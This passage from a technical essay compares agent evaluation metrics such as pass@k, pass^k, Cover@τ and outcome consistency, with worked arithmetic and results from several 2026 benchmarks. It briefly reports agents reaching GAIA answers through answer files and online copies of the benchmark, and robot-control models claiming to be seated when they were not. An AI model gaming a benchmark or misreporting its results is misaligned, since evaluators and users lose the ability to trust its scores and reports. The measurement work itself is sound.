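If a correct refund saves $5 and a wrong one costs $95, the success rate must be above 95% to make a profit. A company that gave every task to either Model A or Model B would lose $45 per job on average. If it could select the tasks, it would find none worth giving to Model A, but it would earn $5 per job by giving Model B the half of the tasks that it always gets right. Cover@0.95, the share of tasks with a success rate of at least 95%, shows this difference directly, while pass^k shows it only roughly.

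Some accounts of pass^k also confuse repeating one task with doing several different ones. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* says that an agent that handles 70% of flight changes correctly has a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row. That figure is right if the customers bring different requests and 70% is the average over all of them, but it isn't pass^3, which would be higher if some requests were easier than others. The explainer also warns that more than half of customers might need human help. That would be true if each customer brought at least two requests, but with one request each, only 30% would need help.

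*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, draws a similar unsupported conclusion. It calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But pass^8 applies to repeated runs of one task, and eight users would rarely bring the same task. The estimate is also very rough for a single task. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%. The unbiased formula is correct on average, but with ten runs it gives 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine, 100% after ten and zero after fewer than eight.

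Multi-step work raises the same problem. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, prefers pass^k partly because people give agents several steps and are happy only when all of them work. But the steps of a job are usually different tasks. Model B has a pass^5 of 50%, yet it would complete only 3.1% of jobs with five unrelated steps. pass^k is never lower than average accuracy to the power k, so it tends to overstate success on such jobs. Testing the whole job as a single task is safer.

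### Matching the measure to the use

Anthropic's guide to evaluations recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as customer-facing agents. For coding, it says pass@1 is often the most interesting figure because developers want a solution on the first try. This advice is sensible, but the right choice also depends on whether tasks recur, how serious a failure would be, and who checks the results.

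| Use | Suitable measure | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Varied work, each task tried once | Average accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of task comes up | Failures cost about the same |
| Unattended repetition of known tasks | Cover@τ, or pass^k if one failure spoils the series | The tested tasks are the ones that will recur |
| Automatic search with retries | pass@k, together with the cost of an attempt | The checker is reliable |
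| Drafts for a person to review | A figure between pass@1 and pass@k | The person can recognize a good draft and has time to read several |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | The success rate on each task and the cost per success | An attacker can choose the task and try again |

### Unattended work

In *New Paper*, an essay about their research on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish automation from augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the work. They argue that assistants can be held to a lower standard of reliability because someone reviews their output, and that variety can even be an advantage. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless. For workflows that run unattended, they suggest that companies set reliability thresholds that agents must meet before deployment, much as aviation requires certification.

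They also consider the objection that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They answer that unattended, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt agents are on course to reach that level. Arithmetic supports the need for such high accuracy. If average accuracy is a, pass^k lies between a^k, when every task has the same success rate, and a, when the model solves each task either every time or never.

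| Average accuracy | Lowest possible pass^100 | Highest possible pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

An average accuracy of 99% is little help in predicting whether a typical task will succeed 100 times in a row, but at 99.999% it is almost certain to. The accuracy needed depends on the number of repetitions, since an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on a task will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 runs.

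Developers use consistency in a similar way when they test for regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. Anthropic separates capability evaluations, which contain tasks that an agent still finds hard, from regression evaluations, which it should pass nearly 100% of the time. Tasks can move from the first group to the second as the agent improves. Five of Model B's ten tasks would make a good regression suite, because any failure would suggest that something had broken. None of Model A's would, since it fails half the time anyway. Even slight inconsistency makes failures harder to interpret. If an agent has a 98% success rate on each of 50 tasks, at least one task will fail in 64% of runs of the suite even when nothing has changed.

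### Retries and drafts

Yao and colleagues consider pass@k suitable for tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can verify a solution. Brooker is more sceptical, because a large enough k makes almost any model look good. Brooker still accepts the measure where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is involved.

Under those conditions, a cheap but inconsistent model can be the best choice. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 250 software projects with hidden security flaws to find and repair, with four runs per task.

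| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Tasks solved all four times | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 | $0.04 |

GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks every time, but its lead of six over Opus is too small to mean much. The evidence that Opus gained more from retries is stronger. Opus solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. If the two were equally good, a split like this would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. DeepSeek gained the most of the three. Four of its runs cost 16 cents and included a correct repair for 73.6% of the tasks, a higher share than Opus achieved in a single run costing $1.85.

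However, a defender would need to know which repair had worked to benefit. In the benchmark, repaired programs are tested with exploits written for the hidden flaws, which a defender still looking for those flaws does not have. The program's ordinary tests show only that it still runs properly. The pass@4 figures are therefore a best case for this kind of work.

A poor checker can even make retries harmful. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones, and the model tries up to five times, stopping when the checker accepts an answer. Model A then ends with a correct answer 66.6% of the time instead of 96.9%, and more tries would not raise this above 66.7%. On the tasks that Model B can't solve, a wrong answer gets past the checker 50% of the time with one try and 96.9% of the time with five. Some real checkers are this poor. When Barres and colleagues had five models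 grade runs without the benchmark's own checks, four missed more than half of the failures.

When a person checks the drafts, time matters too. A reviewer who reads up to five drafts per task and stops at the first good one will read an average of 1.9 from Model A and 3 from Model B, because on half of the tasks all five of Model B's drafts are bad.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 149 requests to adapt laboratory procedures, with a grading model giving partial credit for each answer. It also reports the best score among k attempts, because a scientist can compare several answers before acting on one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were too close to separate on single attempts, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead on the best of ten. Its answers varied more, with some weaker and some more complete. The paper calls the best-of-k score an upper bound, since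 it assumes that the scientist always picks the best answer. For someone who reads only one answer, Kimi K3's extra variety would bring no advantage on average and a greater risk of a bad answer.

### Dangerous capabilities

In tests of dangerous capabilities, the concern is occasional success rather than occasional failure, because a model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to an attacker. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by the AI security testing company Irregular, argues that a 1% success rate suggests little ability, but an attacker may be able to afford hundreds or thousands of attempts and often needs only one success. It proposes expected cost as a measure. If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, for an expected cost of $200.

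The expected number of attempts per success must be calculated separately for each task. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on one attack and 1% of the time on another. Its average accuracy of 50% implies two attempts per success, but the easier attack needs about one and the harder one about 100. A model that averages 1% over 100 attack tasks might succeed 1% of the time on each, or every time on one and never on the rest. If an attacker is free to choose the target, they could rely on the second model for that one attack.

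Official evaluators also treat occasional success as important. The UK AI Security Institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker with seven attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Failure in every run is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, since a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 3%.

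Retries help an attacker more when failed attempts have fewer consequences. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws can try thousands of times unnoticed. But an attacker breaking into a guarded network may alert the defenders with the first mistake, so the chance of success on a single attempt matters most there.

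## Agreeing with itself versus being right every time

An agent that fails a task on every run scores zero on that task under pass@k, pass^k and Cover@τ, even though its results are perfectly repeatable. Outcome consistency rewards this repeatability because it measures how much repeated runs on a task agree, whether they succeed or fail. Solve consistency rewards only repeated success.

### A formula for agreement

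Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, calculate outcome consistency from the variance of the results, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

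The researchers replace p with the observed share of successes and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that passes four of five runs on a task gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36, and so does one that passes one of five.

If a model's chance of success on a task, p, is 0.8, two runs both succeed 64% of the time and both fail 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The score is twice the chance of agreement minus 1, which gives 0.36. That looks worse than the behavior it describes because a score of zero means 50% agreement, the rate for a model that succeeds at random half the time.

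The table applies the formula to two extreme cases and to the three imaginary models that average 50%. Model A's result is uncertain on every task, Model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and Model C is a mixture.

| | Average accuracy | Outcome consistency | Share of solvable tasks solved in five runs out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0 | 3.1% |
| Model B | 50% | 1 | 100% |
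| Model C | 50% | 0.6 | 44.6% |
| Always fails | 0% | 1 | no solvable tasks |
| Always succeeds | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Averaged over tasks, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4 × (average accuracy − pass^2), so it adds no information beyond those two figures.

### The mistake in the preprint

The first version of the study used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, explains the error. The preprint divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate, which is p(1 − p), not 0.25. But it calculated the variance of the runs with a small-sample correction, which made it K/(K − 1) times larger for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every mixed result. Subtracting that from 1 gave −0.25, which the formula raised to zero.

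Princeton attributes the error to the small-sample adjustment. But removing only the adjustment would still have given a score of zero, because the ratio would have been 1. The corrected formula works because it also divides by 0.25.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint's figures can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In their essay about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported scores of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, but the final version also changed the list of models and the test set-up, so the change in formula does not explain the whole difference.

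### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The study tested agents on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA. Its questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

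Each of the 15 agents ran each of the 191 tasks five times, for a total of 14,325 runs. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. They made further runs with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

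Before the final runs, Princeton also blocked three ways an agent could find GAIA's answers. The agent could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to online copies of the benchmark.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is still low and that agents able to solve a task often don't solve it on every run. They also measured whether agents worked the same way each time. All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). The cost and time of a run also varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

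Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the formula gives a small model a perfect consistency score on every task it always fails. The tracker's leaderboard shows how much this can matter. The last two columns below can be calculated from the first two, because with five runs pass^2 is average accuracy minus 5/16 of (1 − outcome consistency).

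| Average accuracy | Outcome consistency | After a success, the next run succeeds | After a failure, the next run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 94% | 77% |
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 92% | 72% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% | 72% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 65% | 87% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 63% | 92% |

The agent with 79.1% accuracy and the one with 16.7% have almost the same outcome consistency, but the first is mostly repeating successes while the second is mostly repeating failures. A customer who got a correct answer yesterday can rely on the first agent far more than on the second to answer correctly again.

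Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised every agent's accuracy but didn't reliably raise consistency. This is expected because agents fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, which the consistency formula scores as perfect agreement.

### Two limits of the corrected formula

One limit of outcome consistency is that it can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model has always failed a task and a new version solves it 30% of the time. Outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.16. As the success rate rises further, the score falls to zero at 50% and returns to 1 only when the model never fails. A developer maximizing outcome consistency alone would have reason to reject the new version.

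On GAIA, the researchers expected consistency to be lowest on questions of medium difficulty, but for most models it rose or fell steadily as the questions got harder. They think some models were more consistent on hard questions because they failed them every time.

The other limit comes from the small number of runs. A pure coin-flipper should score zero, but five flips can never split evenly. It gets five identical results 1 time in 16 and scores 1, a four-to-one split 5 times in 16 and scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split 10 times in 16 and scores 0.04. The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. In general, if the true score is C, the average score from n runs is

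C + (1 − C)/n.

The same coin-flipper would average 0.5 with two runs and 0.05 with twenty, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Princeton said it aimed to describe the runs it observed, and the formula is correct for that purpose. To estimate how an agent would behave in future, one can reverse the effect by computing (5 × score − 1)/4. This changes the published range of 0.55 to 0.87 to about 0.44 to 0.84. The agents' ranking stays the same because every score changes by the same rule.

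### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's best-known claim is that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Its overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The score rose moderately on τ-bench but barely changed on GAIA. Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

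On the leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, so the more accurate agents are nearly always the more reliable ones. Gains in reliability look small partly because robustness scores already lie between 0.84 and 0.99, which leaves little room for improvement. Predictability also depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Outcome consistency correlates much more weakly with accuracy, at about 0.4, largely because the weakest agent scores so well on it.

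Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the current trend stayed linear, agents would reach full reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The study used only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and one scaffold for each. It provides good evidence that recent agents still give mixed results on repeated runs, but weaker evidence that the gap between reliability and accuracy is growing.

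### The steady and varying parts of error

Another line of research looks only at failures and asks whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

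For coding tasks, they applied this split to unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program. Suppose a model's code passes one test with probability p. Counting a pass as 1, the average result is p, so

bias² = (1 − p)² and variance = p(1 − p).

On a single test, the two add up to the failure rate, 1 − p, so variance's share is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, the success rate. Over many tests, the share is the chance that a failed test would pass if the model tried again. If each task has one pass-or-fail check, the share is 50% for Model A, 0% for Model B and 20% for Model C.

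A pass-or-fail result on a multiple-choice question doesn't show which wrong option a model picked. A model that always picks the same wrong option has no variance, but if it spreads all its choices evenly over three wrong options, variance makes up a third of its squared error. Outcome consistency would be 1 in both cases because every answer is wrong.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tests included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. In all of them, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

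Longer reasoning usually indicates a harder question, so they also compared runs on the same question. They divided the runs at the median length and found that variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half. This comparison is more informative because accuracy was similar in both halves, so the difference must come from how the errors were distributed.

Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. Averaging several answers to each question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged,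 as theory predicts. An agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The paper concluded from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) objected in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" is a misleading name for this ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. The arithmetic for a single test supports this objection. If a model's success rate rises from 10% to 90%, it makes a ninth as many errors, but variance's share of them rises from 10% to 90%.

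RobertM also argued that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the paper's researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. Those two were the tiny imitation models and a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI systems by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither provides much evidence about large language models, so RobertM's argument is stronger on this point. The team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised its summary to say that the measure is separate from the overall error rate.

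*The Hot Mess of AI*'s finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent results is better supported, but the cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions best, though a longer route through a coding task could also lead to more varied programs. Either way, unusually long reasoning would be a useful warning that another run might end differently. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the paper's ratio combines failures with different causes and remedies, so a high value doesn't show a developer what to fix.

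### Whether the same steps lead to success

Comparing the steps an agent took on different runs is easy, but checking whether it succeeded can take a lot of work. If agents that behaved more consistently also succeeded more often, a company could spot unreliable agents without grading their work.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this idea with six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model ran 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

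To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact, they differ by one change out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. Average similarity was 0.87. The inputs the models gave the tools, such as search terms and message text, were less consistent, with an average score of 0.69.

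Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct. When a model used very similar sequences of tools across its runs of a task (a similarity of 0.90 or above), 90.2% of those runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more. Agreement in the details was not significantly related to success. Yagubyan concludes that a company can use the consistency of the tool sequence as a sign of reliability, and can catch most of the variation by watching the first two calls, where 60% of the divergences began.

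These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so skipping one both changed the sequence and made the run fail. The analysis also compared combinations of model and task, and clear, easy tasks may produce both consistent steps and correct results. The correlation was 0.32, so similarity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success. Early divergence is also unsurprising, since most of the tasks need only one to four calls.

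The study also doesn't test whether a single run that departs from the usual sequence is more likely to fail than the model's other runs on the same task. A monitoring system that flags such departures would depend on that link, and it would miss an agent that leaves out the same necessary step every time.

The Princeton results are a reason not to choose between models by how consistently they order their actions. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, had the second-lowest score on this measure, 0.63, while an agent with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.75. On open-ended tasks, a good agent may score low because it can succeed by several routes, and a poor agent may score higher by repeating the same mistake.

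### Would enough capability make consistency irrelevant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they consider this of little practical use. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Meanwhile, if an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the cause or avoid giving it those tasks, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

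As average accuracy rises above 50%, the formula leaves less room for outcome consistency to vary. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency can range from (2a − 1)², when every task has the same success rate, to 1. At 50% accuracy the lower limit is zero, so consistency can take any value from 0 to 1. The limit is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the consistency score therefore adds almost no information beyond accuracy.

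Leading models are still well below that level on hard benchmarks. The top score of 67.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is compatible with an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.12 to 1. Models' consistency does vary within such ranges. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar averages on the 507 office tasks, but GPT-6 Astra gave the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on 99.

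## Which tasks a model solves, and whether training widens the set

Suppose two models each solve half of a benchmark's tasks every time and never solve the rest. They have the same average accuracy, the same pass@k and pass^k for every k, and perfect outcome consistency, but none of these measures shows whether they solve the same half. A company that already uses one model can handle every task by adding the other if they solve opposite halves, but can handle no additional tasks if they solve the same half.

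### Overlap, union and interaction

The union of two models' solved tasks contains every task that at least one of them solved. Researchers often measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tasks both models solved by the number in the union. If one model solves tasks 1 to 5 and another solves tasks 4 to 8, they share two tasks out of eight, so the index is 25%.

These measures treat each task as simply solved or unsolved. With repeated runs, evaluators can use success rates instead and split each one into four parts:

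success rate = overall average + model strength + task ease + interaction.

A model's strength is its average score minus the overall average, and a task's ease is the average score on that task minus the overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does on a task than expected from the model's strength and the task's ease. If two models solve opposite halves of a benchmark, both average 50% and every task has one success and one failure, so all the variation is interaction. All the variation would come from task ease if they solved the same half.

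Measured rates also contain within-task noise. With only one run per model and task, an evaluator cannot tell this noise from an interaction between model and task, because a lucky success looks the same as one that occurs because the model is unusually good at that task.

### Twenty configurations on 100 workdays

CoworkerBench has enough repeated runs to separate the two. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, using email, chat and a calendar, while language models play its colleagues. A run passes only if the agent meets all of the task's requirements. Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 20 configurations. Each configuration ran every task three times, which made 6,000 runs, 53 of which were never graded.

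The best configuration, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% all three times. In one task with mixed results, it played a television programming director whose schedule change had displaced an advertiser's show. It was not allowed to offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agreed in writing. It passed one run and failed the other two by making the offer too early.

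Other configurations had similar averages but differed in how their successes were spread.

| Configuration | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 55.1% | 69.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
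| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |

Fable solved twelve more tasks than Gemini at least once, although their average accuracy differed by only two points. With 100 tasks and so many configurations to compare, the twelve-task difference is not statistically significant. The effect of reasoning effort on Fable is better established. Going from low to maximum effort raised the share of tasks it solved at least once by 16 points, but the share it solved every time by only 2. Extra reasoning seems to have let Fable solve new tasks, but not reliably.

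Barres and colleagues then split the variation in the eleven models' success rates into four sources, with each model at its highest effort. The interaction between model and task accounted for 36.5%, task difficulty for 24.2%, run-to-run noise for 21.0% and model strength for 18.3%. The match between model and task therefore mattered about twice as much as a model's overall strength. After correction for noise, the average correlation between two models' success rates across the tasks was 0.37. It would be 1 if the same tasks were hard for every model.

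Noise accounts for 21.0% of the variation in rates averaged over three runs. Two runs of the same model on the same task disagreed about 21% of the time, which implies that noise would account for about 44% of the variation in single runs. Averaging over unlimited runs would eliminate the noise, and interaction would then account for 46% of the remaining variation.

How the researchers chose tasks probably also increased interaction's share. They kept a task only if at least one of four models used in development had failed it at least once. This removed the easiest tasks, so the remaining ones differ less in difficulty than ordinary office work would.

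### Why a second model did not beat a second run

Such a large interaction suggests that a mix of models should solve more tasks than a single model. Barres and colleagues tested this by giving the mix and the single model the same number of attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Attempts per task | GPT-6.2 Astra every time | One run from each of the best models |
|---|---|---|
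| Two | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| Three | 84.0% | 85.4% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, because a second attempt can add only so much. It helps only when the first attempt fails, which happens about 32% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra. A second run of the same model recovers about 11 of those 32 percentage points, because the model solves many tasks on some runs but not on others.

The second-best model, Fable 5.2, succeeds 57.3% of the time overall. If its successes were unrelated to Astra's, it would recover about 18 of the 32 points that Astra loses to failures, and the pair would solve 86% of tasks. It recovered only about 11, because many of the tasks Astra fails are also hard for Fable. Fable presumably solved some tasks that Astra never does, but it was less likely than Astra to solve those that Astra solves only sometimes, and the two effects canceled out.

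Mixing models should become more useful as the number of attempts grows, because a single model has fewer unsolved tasks left that it can sometimes solve. The mixed group's small lead at three attempts fits this, though chance could also explain it.

### Unions of many models

Studies with one result per model and task often report more striking differences. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks that require noticing what kind of problem a situation presents. In one task, a company has 48 hours to accept a buyout offer that includes 60 days of exclusivity. An experienced adviser would infer from the deadline that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer, but a model may simply calculate the company's value. A model gets no credit for a task if it misses any of the core points.

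Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 61, and GPT-5.4 came second with 47. Both solved 26 of the 82 tasks that at least one of them solved, so their Jaccard index was 31.7%. If Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task that GPT-5.4 did, the index would have been 47/61, or 77%. The top eight models together solved 113 tasks, or 50.7% of the benchmark. Of these 113 tasks, 44 were solved by only one model, 22 by exactly two, and 2 by all eight, so 58% of the solved tasks had only one or two solvers.

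Maloo concludes that no single model is adequate for such work and that systems should send each task to the model best suited to it. This would raise coverage from 54% of the "solvable" tasks to 100%. But the solvable tasks are defined as those that at least one of the eight models solved, so the eight together were bound to reach 100%. A real system would also have to predict which model would succeed.

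The low overlap is also weaker evidence of different abilities than it seems. Maloo ran each model three times but used only the run with the best total score, and acknowledges that noise could explain the result. Even two runs of the same model can have a very low overlap, which is roughly pass^2 (the share of tasks both runs pass) divided by pass@2 (the share at least one passes). On CoworkerBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 17.7% at its highest effort, and two of its runs disagreed on 20.1% of tasks. Both runs therefore passed about 7.7% of tasks and at least one passed about 27.8%, which gives an overlap of 28%. The same calculation gives 48% for Kimi K3.1, whose average was almost the same. The 31.7% overlap between Opus and GPT-5.4 is within the range that two runs of one model can produce, at least on another benchmark.

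Some of the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 is probably real. Opus passed half the tasks about advisers with conflicting interests, while GPT-5.4 passed almost none. GPT-5.4 did much better on consulting and strategy. However, these categories are small, and Maloo compared the models after seeing which tasks each had passed.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, found much more overlap in the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of tests for models that control robots or simulated bodies. Its 157 planning tasks include household chores and science experiments in simulation. The best of ten models, OpenAI's Astra, solved 126. Gemini 4 Argon solved about 110, including 11 that Astra did not, and the other eight models added five more, for a total of 142. Of the 137 tasks that Astra or Gemini solved, both solved about 99, an overlap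 of about 72%.

All ten models failed 15 of the tasks, and eight of those involved sitting down. In one case, two models each walked up to a couch, gave the command to sit and reported that they were seated, but the simulator's check showed that they were not. Another model of the same kind would probably fail such a task too. The study ran each model only once per task, so it can't show whether Astra would have solved, on a second run, some of the 16 tasks that it failed and at least one other model solved.

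The arena also shows how interaction between models and tasks can change a ranking. On tasks that require moving objects, Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 47.8% to 44.0%. The 182 tasks came from 13 older collections, and one that suited Opus particularly well supplied 50 of them. When Huang and colleagues reweighted the same results so that each collection counted equally, Gemini led by 47.4% to 44.5%.

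### How chance enlarges the union

An extra run or model can add tasks to the set solved at least once, but never remove any. Suppose eight copies of the same model each independently have a 10% chance of solving any task in a benchmark. Each copy solves about 10% of the tasks, and together they solve about 57%. On average, 38% of the tasks have exactly one solver and 15% have exactly two, so about 93% of the solved tasks have only one or two solvers. The copies seem to differ in which tasks they can solve, even though they are identical.

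A fair comparison therefore compares the tasks solved by at least one of several models with those solved by the best single model given the same total number of runs, as in CoworkerBench. KWBench and the arena do not do this.

A model can also, by chance, fail every run of a task it is able to solve. A model with a 10% success rate on a task fails eight runs in a row 43% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate does so 92% of the time. The number of tasks solved at least once therefore depends on the number of runs, so comparing one model's total from three runs with another's from eight would be misleading.

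An unchanged coding agent can solve different tasks from one run to the next. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It solved 10 tasks in all eight runs, 83 in none, and 35 in only some. When Nguyen repeated the test, the total score moved by only 1.17 percentage points. In another experiment, six set-ups of a larger model each solved between 37 and 44 of 70 tasks, and Nguyen detected no difference between any two of them. Yet on 25 tasks, some set-ups succeeded and others failed. The design of the set-ups may not explain these mixed results, because repeated runs of a single agent can produce a similar share of them.

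Grading errors also enlarge the union, because a single wrongly accepted run can add a task to it. Human reviewers agreed that 85 runs on earlier versions of the CoworkerBench tasks had failed, but the automatic judge had passed eight of them. If such errors were independent, an agent that failed a task every time would still have about a 26% chance of at least one pass in three runs. The same errors would affect average accuracy much less.

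A threshold above zero, as in Cover@0.2, reduces both problems, because one lucky or wrongly graded run out of 20 is no longer enough for a task to count. But it also leaves out tasks that the model really can solve, but only rarely.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's breadth?

Whether to count rare successes is central to a dispute about how companies train reasoning models. A base model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This usually raises average accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

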